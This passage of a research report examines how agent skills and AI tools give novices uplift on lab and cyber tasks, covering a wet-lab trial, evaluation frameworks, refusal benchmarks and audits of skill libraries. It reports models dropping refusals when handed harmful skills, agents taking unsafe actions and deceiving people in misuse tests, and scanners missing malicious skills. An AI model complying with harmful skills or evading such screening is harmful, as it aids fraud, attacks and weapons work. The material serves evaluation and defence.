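| Completed the task | 12 |

Twelve people succeeded at the work that followed, which is 21% of the original count of 56 or 41% of the corrected count of 29. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

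If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the manual work. Even so, more than half would still have failed. Bad advice and lack of manual skill were therefore both large obstacles in this task.

The episode also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices who can't evaluate what a model tells them. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught the errors. A program that checked the choice of parts could also have caught them, even if the novice didn't understand why they were wrong.

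### How far the 2025 results apply to newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only on day 28. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find a larger benefit, but they based this prediction on transcripts and did not test new participants in a laboratory.

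The results for people without AI should last longer. They give a baseline for what novices can do with the internet, which experts had disagreed about. The interval for the models' effect should not be treated as a limit on what newer models can add. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, partly because later tools may make models easier to use.

Other features of the trial could have made novices perform better than they would outside it. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. On the other hand, the novices had only eight weeks to learn laboratory work, and a determined person could take longer.

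A new trial would settle more than another written test. In a post for METR (2026), another of the trial's senior authors proposes running a trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies kept releasing new models. Written tests are faster, but they can leave out the messiness of laboratory data. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for its new set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

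### Turning a written protocol into a script

A program can take over manual steps only if it controls a machine that performs them. The written protocol must also be exact. An experienced person knows how to "mix gently", but a robot needs a volume, a speed and a number of repetitions. Several projects now use models to translate protocols into exact instructions. For example, *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) has models check each other's work, and *LabCompiler* (2026) starts from imperfect protocols and divides the work between people and machines.

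Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories from plain-language requests. Software validates each protocol and returns errors for the agent to correct. The agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time in simulated chemistry, biology and materials science laboratories. A simulation tests whether the commands are right, but not whether the experiment works with real samples.

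The software around the model, called the harness, can also check each action before it runs. *Words to World* (2026) describes a test in which a model runs a simulated biology laboratory and chooses one operation at a time. Before each operation, the harness checks the volumes, the risk of contamination, the order of the devices and whether the model has looked at the equipment recently enough. As with the reconciliation script, code handles the checks that someone could specify in advance. The model still has to judge the state of the experiment from camera images and decide what to do after an operation that only partly worked.

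Mistakes do more harm in a laboratory than in a spreadsheet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. A spoiled sample also can't be recovered, whereas a model can rerun a failed program in seconds.

Early demonstrations with real equipment were limited in scope. Coscientist used GPT-4 to design and run chemical experiments on six tasks, and ChemCrow gave a model 18 chemistry tools within a workflow that experts had designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review that discusses both, concludes that such systems can carry out parts of the cycle of designing, making and testing, but are not general scientists that can work unattended.

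#### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger demonstration, in which GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo's robots in Boston to look for a cheaper way to make a standard test protein. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the robots ran more than 36,000 experiments in six rounds over six months. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

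Buntz's account and his interview with Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, show how they divided the work:

| Part of the work | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the measure of success | people |
| Setting limits on the experiments | people |
| Designing the individual reactions | GPT-5 |
| Running the experiments | Ginkgo's robots |
| Improving two of the ingredients partway through | people |

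The last row makes it hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed. The largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to data analysis tools and the internet, which let it read a paper by the team that held the record to beat. Ginkgo's staff introduced the better ingredients in the same round. A comparison using the new ingredients without GPT-5 would have separated these effects.

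The demonstration shows that a model can direct thousands of experiments without a person doing the pipetting. But it used one of the strongest models of the time, on a problem where the robots could repeat similar reactions many times and measure each result. Shetty and her cofounder Jason Kelly told Yellowstone Public Radio that people still need to supply the right questions and constraints.

#### Laboratories for hire

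People can use such robots without owning them. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo opened a remote laboratory to customers in March 2026. A customer can submit a protocol in plain language, and an AI agent immediately gives a price for running it. The customer doesn't need manual skill or the ability to program a robot.

This is still far from ordinary practice. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, cited in the same article, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and only 1% in the wet lab. The answers add up to less than 100%, so each person may have named only one area. If so, the 1% would understate how many see any value there. A laboratory's machines also limit what it can run, and a procedure that needs an unusual movement, or a judgment by eye or touch,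 still needs a person.

### When a person follows the text

The contrast between text and code applies to the steps of laboratory work that are computation. In the DNA task, participants with some of the strongest models of 2025 often chose the wrong parts, although a program could compare the sequences reliably. A weak model that only had to call such a program might give better advice on that step than a strong model working from text. Similarly, in the household tasks, a library of five functions let a small model match GPT-4o.

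For manual laboratory steps, written procedures are much easier to spread than working scripts, although they leave more for the user to do. A script for a computer task works once someone has copied the file, since any computer can run it. A laboratory script also needs a robot, the right materials and a site where the procedure fits, and none of these can be copied.

People also differ from weak models as readers of instructions. They can watch a demonstration, notice that a sample looks wrong and improve with practice, whereas a model with fixed weights can improve only within its context or by saving notes. These human abilities may explain why more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells. But a model can attempt a spreadsheet a hundred times in a day, while a novice may wait days to learn that a step has failed, so unlimited attempts help less in a laboratory.

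The trial does not show how strong the model has to be, because participants could choose among three companies' leading models and nobody had to use a small one. Participants also weren't given a tested procedure, which is what a written skill would add. A trial on harmless tasks could give every novice the same expert procedure and videos, then assign each a small model, a leading model or none. If the small model helped as much as the leading one, a good written skill would be substituting for the model's ability. If only the leading model helped, the skill would be amplifying ability the model already had, even with a person doing the work.

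## Audits and policy documents: what evaluators and library hosts can check

AI companies can test their models before release and train them to refuse dangerous requests, and the hosts of skill libraries can screen what people upload. Whether a skill is a script or a written procedure affects all of these safeguards. The model that runs a script doesn't see its steps, but other programs can analyze code more easily than prose.

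### Testing models with other people's skills

An evaluator who tests only the bare model can badly underestimate what people can do with it. On one SkillsBench task, every model failed without skills, but few failed with them. Small models broke into Incalmo's test networks only when they had its prepared attack software.

The main rules for evaluators already call for more than testing a model by itself. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), companies should test models with tools and scaffolding (software built around a model, such as a harness) like those they expect people to use. They should also try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as someone misusing the model would. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI plans to test with the best scaffolds available at the time. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes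 tool use among the abilities a risk assessment must cover.

All three documents predate agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, so none of them mentions skills. A public skill still fits the idea of scaffolding that users can be expected to have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. That wording concerns the help a person gets, so it could cover help that depends on a skill someone else wrote. It leaves open whether a model "has" an ability that a downloaded script supplies. OpenAI may address such questions soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a new version of its framework.

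Even a thorough test with the best available scaffold becomes outdated when someone publishes a better skill. Company frameworks also focus on the strongest models, while a good script matters most for weaker ones. Anthropic recommends that rules spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is reasonable for most purposes, but such rules could miss a small model that becomes dangerous only with a script.

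A more informative test would give several models the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, first with no skill, then with an expert's written procedure, and then with a tested script. If the smallest model passed only with the script, evaluators would know that the script lowers the minimum capability the task requires, and that restricting the strongest model would do little to prevent misuse once the script was public.

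### Whether models refuse harmful skills

In practice, reading a harmful procedure seems to make a model less likely to refuse, even though a written skill gives it more chance to notice the danger than a script does. With a script, the model may see only a name, a description and the required inputs.

In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 200 skills whose intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies. Of these, 130 were for prohibited purposes such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development. The other 70 gave advice or made decisions in fields such as medicine and insurance, which the policies allow only if a qualified person reviews the output and users know that AI produced it. The researchers took 138 of the skills from two public libraries and wrote the other 62, mostly for categories rare in the libraries.

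Each model received a harmful request alone, the same request with the skill, or the skill with a request to plan its use but no stated harmful task. These are the average refusal rates:

| What the model received | Prohibited uses | High-risk advice and decisions | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no skill | 91.3% | 0.7% | 59.6% |
| Harmful request and skill | 65.0% | 0.5% | 42.4% |
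| Skill, no harmful task stated | 14.7% | 0.5% | 9.8% |

The models evidently identified most requests for prohibited uses as harmful, but adding a skill made them more likely to help anyway. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o refused 83.8% of the prohibited requests without a skill and 26.2% with one, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused at least 99% either way. But GPT-5.4 Mini refused only half of the prohibited skills without a stated harmful task.

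The models wrote plans but did not carry them out, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. GPT-5.4 Mini graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed with human reviewers about refusals in 92% of a sample of 99 answers, so grading errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues left all scripts out of the benchmark, partly to prevent misuse, so the results don't show how often models refuse to run a harmful program. They do suggest that models rely heavily on the user's request when deciding whether to refuse. A model with a script still sees that request, so hiding the procedure in the script may reduce protection less than one would expect. Evaluators could test this by running each harmful skill both as a script and as a written procedure, with the same description and request.

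Many open-weight models also rarely refuse harmful tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone-operating agents on tasks that misuse the phone. Four open models never refused, and the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of tasks at the first step. Commercial models refused only somewhat more often on some kinds of misuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the first step and 1.4% of fraud tasks.

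Some weak models seem safe because they can't do the task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals based on harm from statements that the model is unable to act. A skill can remove that inability, so an evaluator who counted both as refusals would overestimate how safe a weak model remains once it has a working script.

#### Harmless skills that help with harmful tasks

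Even a model that refused every harmful skill could use a harmless one for a harmful purpose. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five small models, including Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.4 nano, ordinary written skills with no harmful goals or intentionally unsafe instructions. The skills raised success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, they also raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by 10.3 points and the share that completed the harmful task by 6.1 points.

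Most of that last increase came from simulated household tasks, such as putting a phone in a microwave, where completion rose by 12 points. On AgentHarm, whose tasks include cybercrime and fraud, completion rose by only 2.4 points. The skills were general procedures, so this is weak evidence about how much a skill written for a dangerous task would add. But the result shows that a library without harmful skills can still help people misuse weak models.

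Zhang, Shen and colleagues added a program that examined each action before it ran, which worked better than relying on the agent's judgment. The program cut the share of runs with an unsafe action by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. Such a check doesn't depend on whether the skill is a script or a written procedure, but whoever runs the harness has to choose to use it.

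### What audits of public libraries have found

Audits of skill libraries report very different rates because they look for different problems. Some look for malicious skills, which attack the person who installs them, for example by stealing passwords. Others look for harmful skills, which do what the user wants but hurt someone else. Most screening targets malicious skills, although only harmful ones spread dangerous procedures.

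| Audit | What it looked for | Skills | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | security weaknesses, deliberate or not | 42,447 collected | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues | malicious skills | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Jiang, Zhang and colleagues | harmful skills | 98,440 | 4.9% |

A host that screened only scripts would ignore most of its library, since the first audit found them in only 11.5% of skills.

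Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 malicious skills in the second row by hand and confirmed malicious intent in only 95. The number of malicious skills can rise quickly when someone attacks a library. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that involved at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it.

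The screening for harmful skills was rough. GPT-5.4 Mini read each skill's name, description and section headings three times and scored the risk of each kind of policy violation. It did not examine the scripts. Two people reviewed 500 of the higher-scoring skills and found that 74% of those above the chosen cutoff were harmful. If that rate held for every flagged skill, the share of harmful skills would be about 3.6% instead of 4.9%, plus any that scored too low for the reviewers to see.

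"Harmful" also covers much more than dangerous procedures. About a third of the 4,858 flagged skills fell in the high-risk group, which includes financial advice without human review. The audit flagged 1,134 skills for cyberattacks but only 24 for weapons development and 10 for attacks on critical infrastructure. This fits the fact that a script can carry out a computer attack, while laboratory work usually needs hands-on skill. But people with the most dangerous procedures may be the least likely to publish them under a searchable title.

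Users download harmful skills. On ClawHub, the library that publishes download counts, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a skill or whether it worked.

### Checking code and checking prose

A library host can check a program in more ways than it can check a page of instructions. It can scan the code for known attacks, run it in isolation and watch what it does, and require a digital signature that shows who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), existing analysis programs can also identify what a script in a common programming language might do, such as read files or contact a website.

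*Scientific Agent Skills* notes that the test suites required for its research library may not cover every path through the code, so these checks can still miss errors.

Written procedures are harder to check than scripts because the agent decides which commands to run. Approving the text therefore doesn't let a library host review those commands in advance. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 40 skills with those that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. The agent rarely copied commands exactly and usually recombined them, so a rule that allowed only the documented commands would have blocked almost everything it did.

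#### How well scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which public libraries use, on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Some apply fixed rules, such as looking for code that reads passwords and then contacts a website. Others add a language model that reads the skill. These are some of the results:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
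|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | AI agent using Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The clearest comparison of code and prose comes from a test set whose attacks are written in ordinary language. Skill-scanner caught 7.5% of them using rules alone and 96.8% using Qwen3.6. A second scanner improved from 11.8% to 64.5%. Prose is a serious obstacle to rule-based scanners, but much less of one to scanners that use a language model. Natural-language instructions account for only about a quarter of the attacks that rule-based scanners missed, however, and most of the rest involved behavior that no rule described.

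Scanners that use language models had a different weakness. In about three quarters of their misses, they detected the problem but rated it too low or dismissed it. Yang and colleagues improved skill-vetter's overall accuracy in eight of nine settings by rewriting only its instructions, so miss rates can probably fall below current levels.

False alarms may be the bigger problem for a host. Suppose a library has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, close to the rate in Liu and colleagues' audit. At skill-vetter's error rates, the host would catch about 149 of them but also flag about 6,300 harmless skills, so only one flagged skill in 43 would be malicious. The real number of false alarms could be lower, because the test set contained harmless skills that look suspicious, but people would still have to review many of them. One of ClawHub's scanners warns against installing 45.8% of the library's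 skills, so often that users may learn to ignore the warning. Scanning itself costs little, at about a tenth of a cent per skill for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6.

These figures cover only malicious skills. The study counts it as a false alarm when a scanner flags a skill for harmful content, because a skill that helps its user commit fraud, for example, doesn't attack that user. A scanner that was perfect by this standard would therefore pass a reliable program for breaking into other people's computers.

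A skill's purpose may be easier to judge from prose than from a script. A written skill usually explains what it is for, while analysis of a script shows which files and connections it uses. Software for testing a company's own network can use the same files and connections as software for attacking someone else's. A program that only calculates may use no suspicious files or connections, even if its result is dangerous. Hosts that want to limit dangerous procedures need reviewers who understand the field, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive categories.

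Many hosts don't yet do the simpler kind of checking. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication, unlike OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store, which closed in 2024. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, or for Skills.Rest. But Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that Skills.Rest describes automated scans and manual reviews.

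### Copies that remain after removal

Removing a skill from a library doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Scripts and written procedures are both ordinary files that take seconds to copy. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills found in public libraries, but only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, including copies of skills in other collections. Hosts could have caught many of the copies by comparing new uploads with known malicious files.

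Copies of a written procedure keep their value better than copies of a script. A procedure is still useful after people translate, summarize or reword it, so the knowledge keeps circulating even if a host bans one file. A script has to stay exact to work and needs maintenance, so users stop getting updates when a host removes the original.

A script that still works helps a weak model more than a paraphrase of it does. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acted on a similar judgment when they released their benchmark. They share only the text of the skills, withhold the scripts and review each request for access.

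### Acting on libraries or on models

Action on libraries affects every model, including those that nobody monitors. It also makes skills harder to find, and in the 34,198-skill study, agents lost much of the benefit of skills when they had to search for them. A host can accomplish a lot by reviewing a few accounts, because the most active 10% of harmful-skill authors wrote 33% of the harmful skills on ClawHub and 48% on Skills.Rest.

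However, a removed skill can become unnecessary as open-weight models improve. In SkillsBench, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points. At a hypothetical improvement of two points a month on the same tasks, open models would gain as much without skills in about eight months. Removing the skills would then delay users by at most that long. Computer attacks have followed this pattern, with newer models needing Incalmo less.

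Removing a skill has a longer-lasting effect when the skill contains something models won't learn from public text, such as an unpublished method or an expert's corrections, than when it only organizes steps a better model would work out unprompted. Even the strongest model in SkillsBench gained almost 16 points from skills, so a library can remain worth screening after the weakest models have caught up.

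A company that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, block dangerous requests and ban accounts, whatever form a skill takes and even if no library lists it. Anthropic has committed in its policy to use classifiers that screen for chemical and biological weapons work and to keep searching for misuse. These measures work best against written skills that only the best models can follow, because users of those skills have to go through a company that can refuse.

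AI companies' policies are weakest against a script that a small open model can run, because the user needs no account, the model may never refuse, and no company sees the attempt. Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem, writing that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A library host can take down a skill the day after someone reports it, but a developer can't recall open model weights that people have already downloaded, so the decision to release them is irreversible. A developer who tests an open-weight model only without skills, or only with written procedures, could make that decision without knowing what the model can do with a good script.
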